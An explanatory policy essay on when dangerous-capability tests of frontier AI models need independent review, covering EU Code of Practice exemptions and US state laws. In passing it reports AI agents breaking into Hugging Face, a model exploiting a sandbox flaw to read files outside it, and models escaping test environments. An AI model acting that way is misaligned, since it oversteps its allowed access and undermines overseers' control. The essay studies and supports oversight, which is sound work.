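# When dangerous-capability tests of AI models need independent outside review before release

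## What the tests are and what outside review can mean

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. Companies that build the most capable models run these tests before they release a new one. The tests usually cover biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and some developers also test how much a model could speed up AI research. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute also run evaluations, as do nonprofits including METR, which studies what AI systems can do on their own, and SecureBio, which tests models' abilities in biology.

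Companies still do much of the testing themselves, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026. The developer picks the tests, runs them, interprets the scores and decides whether to release the model. Outsiders usually learn the outcome from a "system card", the safety report that comes with a new model. That may be good enough for some tests, but for others a regulator or a customer might reasonably want an independent review.

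### From threat scenario to release decision

An evaluation starts from a threat scenario, which specifies who might do harm and which steps the model could help them with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 rating of companies' safety policies, expects each policy to describe a step-by-step causal pathway from the model's help to the harm. It gave one company 10% on this point because the company's policy described no such pathway.

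Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 sets out the two scenarios the company uses for chemical and biological weapons. In the first, CB-1, the model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy a known weapon. In the second, CB-2, it replaces the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit to develop a new weapon. Each scenario also defines a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards.

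Next come the tasks. Nobody can responsibly test the scenario itself. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* makes the point that directly exploring a capability for large-scale harm would be dangerous, so evaluators use proxies and then need evidence that the proxies are good ones. For CB-1 Anthropic used three automated proxies:

- two long virology tasks on acquiring a pathogen from start to finish;
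- the Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice set with images;
- a test of whether the model can design DNA fragments that slip past the screening that gene-synthesis companies apply to orders.

For CB-2, it relied mainly on human experts who worked with the model and rated its help. It also used two automated tasks in biological sequence design and prediction.

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test. It matters because a model with its safeguards on will refuse many of these tasks, and refusals look like inability in the scores. Anthropic therefore took several of its scores from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version without the safeguards that produce refusals. Evaluators also rewrite prompts, train the model further on the subject, or build software around it that supplies tools and lets it work through many steps. Too little elicitation can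 produce a false negative, where the test fails to detect a dangerous capability that the model has. The AI Security Institute admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to bring out as much ability as a well-motivated attacker could.

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, for which Anthropic's threshold for concern was 0.80. On the Virology Capabilities Test it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. On the DNA test it met all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens.

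These numbers did not establish whether the model crosses either threshold. Anthropic concluded that the model may cross CB-1, and it applies the safeguards for that level as a precaution. It concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. The evidence from human participants behind the CB-2 conclusion was mixed. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero. In a separate exercise on protecting a crop from an engineered pathogen, teams of specialists and teams of generalists both used the model, and graders could not reliably tell their plans apart. Anthropic says it is somewhat uncertain about its CB-2 conclusion.

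Anthropic then released the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for everyone and has safeguards that block high-risk biology, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and has looser safeguards. By then the company had chosen the scenario, the proxies, how much elicitation to do, the threshold for concern and how much weight to give a divided panel. An outside reviewer could disagree with any of these choices.

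### The main forms of test

**Question sets** are the cheapest form of test. The model answers the questions, and a second model usually grades the answers against a rubric written by experts. A developer can test many topics in a few days. But answering set questions doesn't closely resemble real use, and the AI Security Institute warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone.

**Agent tasks** give the model tools and let it act over many steps. Cybersecurity tests commonly use "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a computer or simulated network built for the test and find a hidden string of text. Scoring is automatic, since the model either finds the string or does not. There is an ongoing concern that success may reflect a talent for puzzles rather than real attacking skill, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists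 this among the things a reviewer should check.

**Uplift trials** measure how much better people do a task with a model than without it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources; another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Trials like this come closest to showing whether a model would help people cause serious harm, but they are slow and expensive. The survey covered seven developers and found no such trial at the other six.

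**Laboratory work** tests whether people can carry out a procedure with the model's help, or whether something the model designed works. The AI Security Institute listed no laboratory work among its methods in *Early lessons*. Anthropic has come to doubt that a good score on its DNA test shows whether the designed DNA would be biologically viable, because the automatic grader can pass designs that would not work and fail some that might. A laboratory experiment could settle whether a design works, but an experiment with a dangerous pathogen is itself hazardous.

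### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Review of the result independently checks whether a test's conclusion about the model is sound. Review of the activity independently checks whether running the test is safe and permitted. The two need different reviewers and different evidence. A test can pass either review and fail the other. For example, a developer can run a test in perfect isolation and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

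With a virology question set such as the Virology Capabilities Test, only the result needs review. The model produces answers and a program marks them. No organism is present and the model has no tool with which to reach anything. If the test goes wrong, the damage is a mistaken belief about the model, which could be grave if it leads to a careless release, but the afternoon's testing put nobody in danger. (The questions and answers may need guarding, which is a matter of keeping secrets.)

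When a test gives an agent hacking tools and a network to attack, the result still needs checking, because the agent may have failed from poor tools or too little time rather than a lack of skill. But the agent is also carrying out real attacks, which are harmless only because of containment, the physical or technical barriers that keep what is being tested from affecting the outside world.

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra raised both questions within a few weeks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced in August 2026 that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, the company could no longer rule out the "Critical" level, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An outsider could test that claim about the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the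 company had also tightened its controls on training and evaluations after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and it paused work that did not meet new safeguards. Those steps concern the safety of the testing, and a second opinion on Astra's score would not have shown whether they were sufficient. The release decision depended on the model's capability, and OpenAI planned to open the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers first.

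### Four things an outsider may do

A third-party evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that tests a model or examines the developer's tests. The EU's Code of Practice, which asks for one unless an exemption applies, calls it an "independent external evaluator". The phrase "external review" covers at least four kinds of work, and a developer that reports one kind may not have had the others.

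**An outside reviewer can run its own tests**, using access to the model and methods it chooses. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists outside tests of Beam, an openly downloadable model, by two firms. Gray Swan tested its resistance to manipulation, and Irregular tested its cyber ability. Such testing is the best way to catch a false negative, because an evaluator who draws out a capability the developer missed has more or less proved that the model has it. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. Agreement between several teams using different methods raises confidence, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, but the AI Security Institute considered the science too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe.

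**Re-examining the developer's data.** The outside reviewer checks whether the existing tests measure what they are meant to measure and whether the developer's conclusion follows from the results. The reviewer may also rerun a few tests, especially where a score is close to a threshold. METR (2026) did the analytical part of such a review for Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. With access to some non-public material, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it kept that finding in an updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. That finding means readers should not accept the conclusion on the argument given, though it could still be true. A reviewer who works only from documents will miss faults that appear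 only when someone runs the test.

**Inspecting the conditions of testing.** The outsider checks which version of the model the developer tested, with what tools and time, how the developer isolated it, who had access and what is in the logs. The tools and time bear on the test's result, while isolation bears on the testing itself, which this kind of work examines more directly than the other three. Inspection takes time on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI over a total of six days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Documents alone can mislead an inspector. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI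 safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, argued for interviewing staff because "they tell you what you're missing."

**Auditing compliance with a policy.** The outsider compares what the company did with what it promised or what a standard requires. This includes checking whether the company ran the tests its policy lists, at the stages the policy names, and whether the right person signed off. An audit can catch a skipped step that no test of the model would reveal, but it does not fix a weak policy. A company whose policy describes no pathway to harm could comply with it in full. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" more broadly, for a process that both verifies a company's claims and evaluates its systems and practices. It grades such audits on four levels, according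 to how much the auditor must take on trust. It considers the two highest levels, which include ruling out serious deception by the company, not yet feasible.

### Why the developer's word may fall short

The plainest reason for outside review is that the company deciding whether a model is too dangerous to sell has spent heavily on it and wants to sell it. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure this puts on internal safety teams to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early. The CB-2 verdict above depended on how much weight to give a handful of expert opinions, and a commercial interest can bias such a judgement without anyone lying or even noticing.

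Outside reviewers can also bring expertise that an AI company may lack. A biological test, for example, may need a virologist with years of laboratory experience or an official with classified knowledge of real weapons programmes. Even the Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, accepts that outside assessment is particularly helpful in specialised or classified areas.

Colleagues who built a test together also share blind spots. They tend to believe in the test and leave doubts unspoken. Brundage and colleagues point out that British and American government testers have found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. This is decent evidence that outsiders see things insiders miss, though it does not show how often outside review would have overturned an internal verdict on a dangerous capability.

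Evaluators outside the company are not necessarily independent, either. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. More than 100 signatories to the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) want evaluators that AI companies don't own, that do no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings.

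### What outside review costs

For developers, the most immediate drawback of outside review is delay. The AI Security Institute estimated one to two weeks for a standard assessment and several weeks for one with full expert testing. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR found that SecureBio got four business days for GPT-6 Astra, after cutting down what it had planned to test. So the practical choice may be between a later release and a review too limited to count as one. Outside review also takes money and staff time, and if it remains optional, careful companies bear an expense that their rivals avoid.

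Each additional reader of a biological evaluation is another person who could lose it or pass it on. This matters because a good evaluation describes where an attacker would get stuck and what would help, which is close to being a guide for an attack. The AI Security Institute tries to limit this risk by dividing its staff into named groups that see only what they need, and by using code names for companies and for each test.

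Outside review also exposes the model itself. Serious evaluators ask for the version without refusals because it shows the underlying ability. That is also the version a malicious user would most want, and the evaluators' work may make it even more capable. An outside test can be hazardous in the same way as an internal one, so its safety needs checking too. Anthropic reports that while an external partner was testing Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off software environment for the test, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

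## The European rule and its two exemptions

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act does not require outside evaluators, so a company could meet its duties under the article with its own staff. The article applies to providers (companies that put a model on the market) of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious, large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, these providers must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and keep the model and its hardware secure.

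The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires providers to use independent external evaluators, with two exemptions. Both the duty and the exemptions are in Appendix 3.5 of the chapter on safety and security. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote that chapter. Article 55 lets a provider rely on an approved code to show that it complies, until an official European technical standard exists.

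### What signing commits a provider to

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if a provider signs, the Commission mainly checks whether it follows the Code. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, however. A signatory can opt out of whole chapters, but it must then show compliance on those subjects another way. It can also withdraw its signature at any time. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, also promised some patience with signatories that could not do everything at once.

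A provider that does not sign the Code still has to meet Article 55. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's and explaining the gaps. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. It may argue that its internal tests are enough, but it has to make that argument to the Commission.

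According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 companies had signed the whole Code by September 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) assesses eight developers against Appendix 3.5, four of which (Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) are not listed as signatories.

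### The duty, step by step

The duty covers models with systemic risk. The European Commission presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This threshold is under review, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks. The duty to use an outside evaluator and the "similarly safe" exemption both apply to each risk separately.

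A signatory must complete a full risk assessment, including the outside evaluation, before it puts a model on the market. The lighter tests it runs during development don't have to meet the same standard or involve outside evaluators. After release, a signatory must repeat the assessment if it has good reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance after further training, new tools or a serious incident. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the signatory must complete the new assessment before it puts the changed model on the market. It doesn't have to redo earlier work that is still appropriate.

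The evaluator must run model evaluations to the same standard as the developer's own team, not just comment on the developer's results. It must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and test the safeguards wherever the safety case depends on them. The signatory must provide adequate access, information, computing power and time, and may not store or analyse the evaluator's test runs without permission. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. If OpenAI counted SecureBio's work on GPT-6 Astra towards this duty, the four business days SecureBio had would be hard to defend by that standard.

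To qualify, an evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk, be skilled and experienced in testing models, and have proper information security. An evaluator that needs confidential business information must also agree to protect it.

To count as independent, the evaluator must not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or for its management, and must reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control. The definition does not specify how large a fee creates financial dependence. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets a more specific test for experts the Commission appoints to evaluate models on its behalf. The Commission must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and the expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months.

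The signatory decides whether the risk is acceptable, and the outside evaluator cannot veto that decision. The signatory must send the AI Office a "Model Report" that explains whether and how the outside findings informed the decision and includes any available reports from the evaluators. The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and has received an interim report. The AI Office may therefore see the evaluator's findings only after the model is available to the public.

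After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They cannot normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

### The "similarly safe" exemption

A signatory can skip the outside evaluation for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that meets three conditions.

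- It was on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- The signatory knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models. Another company's model can serve only if the signatory has everything it would need to assess that model fully, including the model's parameters.
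- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The signatory then compares the two models in three ways.

- **Risk scenarios.** After looking for risks, it must not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
- **Benchmarks.** The new model's scores on relevant, state-of-the-art "light-weight" benchmarks must all be lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. A signatory may disregard a minor increase in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
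- **Design.** There must be no known difference in architecture, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and no other reason to think the risk has grown.

If the signatory is unsure, because of measurement error or missing information about the reference model, it must allow a wide enough safety margin. It must also justify the whole comparison in its Model Report.

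The exemption makes most sense for families of models. In a talk, Siméon Campos, in *The EU Code of Practice*, gave the example of a developer that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If it can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, most of the work goes into Opus. Testing the strongest member of a family and sparing the weaker ones seems a sensible use of scarce evaluators. (On the text, the AI Office would need to have the report on Opus before Opus could serve as the reference.)

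The exemption has weaknesses. The signatory chooses the benchmarks and judges what is "minor" and "material", so it decides whether to do without an outsider based on its own results. Light-weight benchmarks are also the evidence least able to reveal a false negative. And any model that was on the market before July 2025 can qualify as the reference model even if no outsider has tested it, though this matters less as those models fall behind the frontier.

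It is also unclear whether version 3 could use version 2 as its reference if version 2 was itself exempted for being similarly safe to version 1. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, but the Code does not specify whether an assessment with an exempted part counts as complete. I would be more comfortable if the Code specified this, since a series of minor increases could otherwise add up to a large one without any outside test.

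Judging a model similarly safe can remove the requirement for an outside test before release. The signatory also no longer has to give outside evaluators free access after release for that risk, or publish a summary of its Model Report.

### A worked example: a small rise in a biology score

Suppose a company called Alder has a model, Alder 4, on the European market. An outside evaluator tested it for biological risks, Alder judged the risks acceptable, and the AI Office has the Model Report. Alder then trains the model further to improve its coding and calls the result Alder 4.1. The new model's score on a set of 400 virology questions rises from 60% to 62%, while its other biology scores stay level or fall. Alder wants to release the update without a new outside evaluation for biology.

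Alder must first decide whether the update requires a new assessment. If its existing safety case still holds after the update, Appendix 3.5 does not apply and Alder needs no exemption. A company can therefore avoid outside review without meeting either exemption, and this route also depends on its own judgement. But the Code gives further training as an example of how a model's abilities can change materially, so we will assume Alder carries out the full assessment.

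Alder 4 is a sound reference model. The benchmark comparison is harder. Two percentage points on 400 questions is eight more correct answers. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 400) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

The rise could therefore easily be due to chance. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 9, so the results are also compatible with a substantial improvement. The Code allows only a negligible margin of error, and a noisy test has a large one, so Alder can't claim the exemption merely because its test is too small to detect a change. It should be able to narrow the interval by comparing the two models question by question or by adding more questions.

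Alder could instead accept that the rise is real but argue that it is minor. That argument is fairly strong if the eight extra answers are textbook facts and Alder 4 was far below the company's capability threshold. It fails if Alder 4 was one point below the threshold, because the same rise puts the new model over it.

Now suppose Alder 4.1 can also control equipment in a remote laboratory, which Alder 4 could not. Its virology scores are the same, but it could now carry out experiments for someone who lacks the skill to do them. This ability creates a materially different risk scenario and is a relevant difference in design, so the exemption does not apply, and would not even if the virology score had dropped.

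The software training may also have raised Alder 4.1's cyber scores by ten points. A valid exemption for biology does not cover cyberattacks, so Alder would need an outside evaluator for that risk.

Finally, suppose the exemption holds, and five months later a study finds that Alder 4 helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work far more than expected. Alder 4 could no longer serve as a safe reference, and Alder would have six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped, including the outside evaluation. It would also have to revisit its safety case for both models.

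### When no qualified evaluator can be found

The other exemption applies when a signatory fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite a proper search. The signatory must start looking early, and the Code's example is a public call open for 20 business days. It must also promptly notify the evaluators it has identified.

This notice goes to the evaluators. The signatory has no duty to warn the AI Office that its search for an evaluator is failing. It must explain in the Model Report how it met the conditions for the exemption, but the AI Office may not get that report until the model is released, which is too late to suggest an evaluator for a review before release. Small and medium-sized companies can ask the AI Office for help earlier.

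The signatory must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Its safety margin already has to allow for weak elicitation and other limits of its tests, so in principle a missing outside evaluation should make release harder. For example, a company might treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it scores slightly below that threshold on internal tests. Samwald and colleagues don't specify how large the adjustment must be, so a company could formally comply by writing one sentence saying it had considered the uncertainty.

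This exemption is reasonable because qualified evaluators are scarce and a company may not find one. But it lets the release go ahead even when the search fails, so a developer with a fixed launch date has little reason to improve an unattractive offer to evaluators. The duty to give evaluators adequate time is some protection, since a company that offered four days and found no takers would struggle to argue that it had made a genuine effort.

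### Containment plays no part in either exemption

A developer can't avoid the outside evaluation by showing that it ran its own tests in a secure, isolated environment, because Appendix 3.5 provides for review of the test results, and isolation matters only for review of the testing itself.

The Code treats containment as part of security. Appendix 4.4 calls for sandboxes around models to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the developer's control, and Appendix 3.4 requires appropriate security when evaluators get deeper access. The Code comes closest to outside review of hazardous testing in Appendix 4.5, which provides for independent security reviews if the company's own expertise is inadequate. Those reviews cover the company's security in general, and a signatory needs no outside approval before it runs a particular hazardous test.

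### How the duty changed in drafting

The first draft, from November 2024, would have required signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The draft named the AI Office and suitable third-party evaluators as possible testers.

Industry objected to the drafts partly on legal grounds. One submission from early 2025 argued that the drafters were treating the Act's recitals, which explain the law, as binding articles. It also called many of the commitments for the most advanced models overly prescriptive and warned that they would lock in safety practices that were still changing quickly. The legal objection has some force against outside evaluation, which Article 55 doesn't mention. The complaint about fixed practices is weaker against outside evaluation, because Appendix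 3.5 leaves the choice of tests open.

In March 2025 the drafters dropped the idea of attaching performance indicators to each commitment and sharpened the reporting duties instead, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The exemption also seems to have been different at that stage, since METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a model policy apparently based on the third draft, has a section on "safely derived models". The term in the final code, "similarly safe or safer", does not require one model to be derived from the other, so it can cover models trained side by side.

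The final text of July 2025 kept outside evaluation as the default and replaced the vague "sufficient" with a rule and two exemptions. It no longer names the AI Office as a possible tester under this duty. In their statement on the final text, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". These phrases don't explain why they chose these exemptions.

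### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission to run its own evaluation or appoint independent experts to do it. Its testers can demand more than Appendix 3.5 guarantees to an evaluator hired by the developer. Under the July 2026 regulation, the Commission can ask for the same access as the provider's employees have and make the provider switch off logging that would show what the testers are doing. In urgent cases, it can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk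 of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

So far the Commission has mostly asked companies for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*; Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set covered security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. A separate set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. In the same report, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, warned that competition could push companies to release insufficiently tested products.

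The Commission took a harder line in September, after news of further incidents with OpenAI's agents. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In November Virkkunen said the AI Office was still analysing the replies to its first requests, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She described testing of very capable models by external experts as an obligation under the AI Act itself, which goes further than the wording of Article 55. The difference hardly matters for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have signed the Code, but it could matter a great deal for Meta, which has not. If the AI Office takes the same view as Virkkunen, a non-signatory will struggle to defend a safety case based entirely on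 internal tests.

The Commission had also just sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions, about models that escaped from their test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

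## American laws, federal arrangements and company policies

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on "frontier" models, the most capable ones, but none requires outside testing before release. California and New York require a developer to disclose how far outsiders took part in its testing. Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit from 2028, but the auditor will check whether the company has followed the law and its own safety policy. The federal government tests models from companies that agree to it. A developer that hasn't signed the EU's Code therefore mostly decides whether outsiders test a model before its US release.

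### What California makes developers disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The European Commission presumes systemic risk at a tenth of that figure, so the Code can cover a model that SB 53 does not.

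Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Google DeepMind therefore could not avoid these duties by counting only its own revenue. A frontier developer with less revenue need only publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form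 does not count. This exclusion makes uplift trials better evidence than question sets, because the comparison group in an uplift trial can use the internet.

A large frontier developer must publish two documents. One is a "frontier AI framework", the company's standing policy on catastrophic risk. It must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including using third parties to assess risks and judge whether safeguards work. A company could probably satisfy the third-party item by writing that it decides case by case.

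The other document is a transparency report on each new model, due before or at release. It summarizes the company's risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company that used no outside evaluators would comply by truthfully saying so. The duty also covers substantially modified versions of older models, but each company explains in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. Giving a model to an outside evaluator doesn't count as releasing it, so a developer can arrange early testing without having to publish anything.

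The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes assessors who test a safety claim by methods of their own choosing from assessors who supplement the developer's staff. Only the first kind is an independent check, but SB 53's word "involved" is loose enough that a company could list both as third-party involvement. OpenAI proposes a stricter standard in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, which says that an outside assessment should disclose which system the assessors tested, what tools and resources they had, how they elicited the system's abilities and how they validated the results. Those details would let a reader of a transparency report judge the outside work, but SB 53 does not require them.

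SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may do more to encourage outside review. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer whose tests honestly missed a danger would usually go unpunished. But a company that has claimed a model is safe may have to show that the claim was reasonable, and an outside evaluation from before the release would be useful evidence. Employees who work on these risks may be the only people who know that the company skipped a test, and SB 53 also protects them if they report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities.

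### New York's version

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026), as codified, repeats most of this and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and requires the transparency report to include the same statement on third-party evaluators.

The New York State Senate's amending bill differs from SB 53 in a few ways. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, which gives the state a stronger case against a company that writes only one vague sentence about outside testing. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law. The bill exempts accredited universities in the state for their academic research, which SB 53 does not. It also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York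 without a current disclosure statement, but that statement covers ownership and contacts, not tests.

### When a company's promise becomes binding

California and New York can both fine a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, so a voluntary promise of outside testing becomes enforceable once the company writes it into that framework. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

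This scenario assumes that Alder, the invented company from the European example, is large enough for both laws to apply. In its framework, Alder promises an outside evaluation of any model that scores within five points of its capability threshold in virology. Alder 5 scores three points below the threshold. Because the launch date is close, Alder releases the model without the evaluation and truthfully reports that no outsider took part. It has complied with the disclosure rule but broken its framework. For a first violation, it faces a penalty of at most $1 million in each state. The $2 million total is less than 0.4% of its revenue, which is more than $500 million.

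If the framework had promised outside evaluation only "where appropriate", Alder would not have violated it. These laws therefore give a cautious legal department a reason to keep the promise vague. Alder could also have deleted the five-point rule before the launch. It would have had to publish the new framework with a justification, but the law allows 30 days for that, so as the law is written, the release could come first.

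*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. Until an attorney general brings a case, nobody will know how precise a promise must be for a court to enforce it.

### Hazardous tests under the state laws

State law does less about the safety of the testing itself. Each framework must cover catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. In California, the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services. The company writes the summaries itself and needs no approval before running a dangerous test.

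The duty to report incidents has a gap here as well. A loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would not qualify on that ground if it injured nobody. It might still qualify if the agents deceived OpenAI to subvert its monitoring, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Whether the break-in met those conditions is arguable. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

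### The Illinois audit

Illinois used the same template and added a requirement for outside audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the law, SB 315, the first in the United States to mandate third-party audits of large AI developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, these companies must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. The duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor early that year would have very little conduct to examine.

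Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on company premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

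The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks and transparency. It must describe material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough power. It must also disclose the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest among the people who carried it out.

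This is a compliance audit, and the act doesn't require the auditor to test the model. In Alder's case, the auditor should discover that the promised evaluation never took place.

The audit could extend to reviewing test results, because the section the auditor checks also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose Alder announces that Alder 5 gives no meaningful help with biological weapons. To decide whether that statement is misleading, an auditor could ask for the underlying tests and discover that the model had refused a third of the questions because its safeguards were on. However, the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies here too, and an auditor could sign off on "substantial" compliance without looking so closely. How closely Illinois auditors examine the science will depend on whom companies hire and what the attorney general comes to expect.

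The act requires yearly audits but doesn't tie them to launches, which limits their value for release decisions. If Alder releases a model in February and the auditor arrives in December, the public will have used the model for ten months, and Alder may already have replaced it. The audit could still improve the next release.

An unfavourable report does not block a model's release or require its withdrawal. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The fines are the same as New York's, and they also apply to a company that fails to have the audit done.

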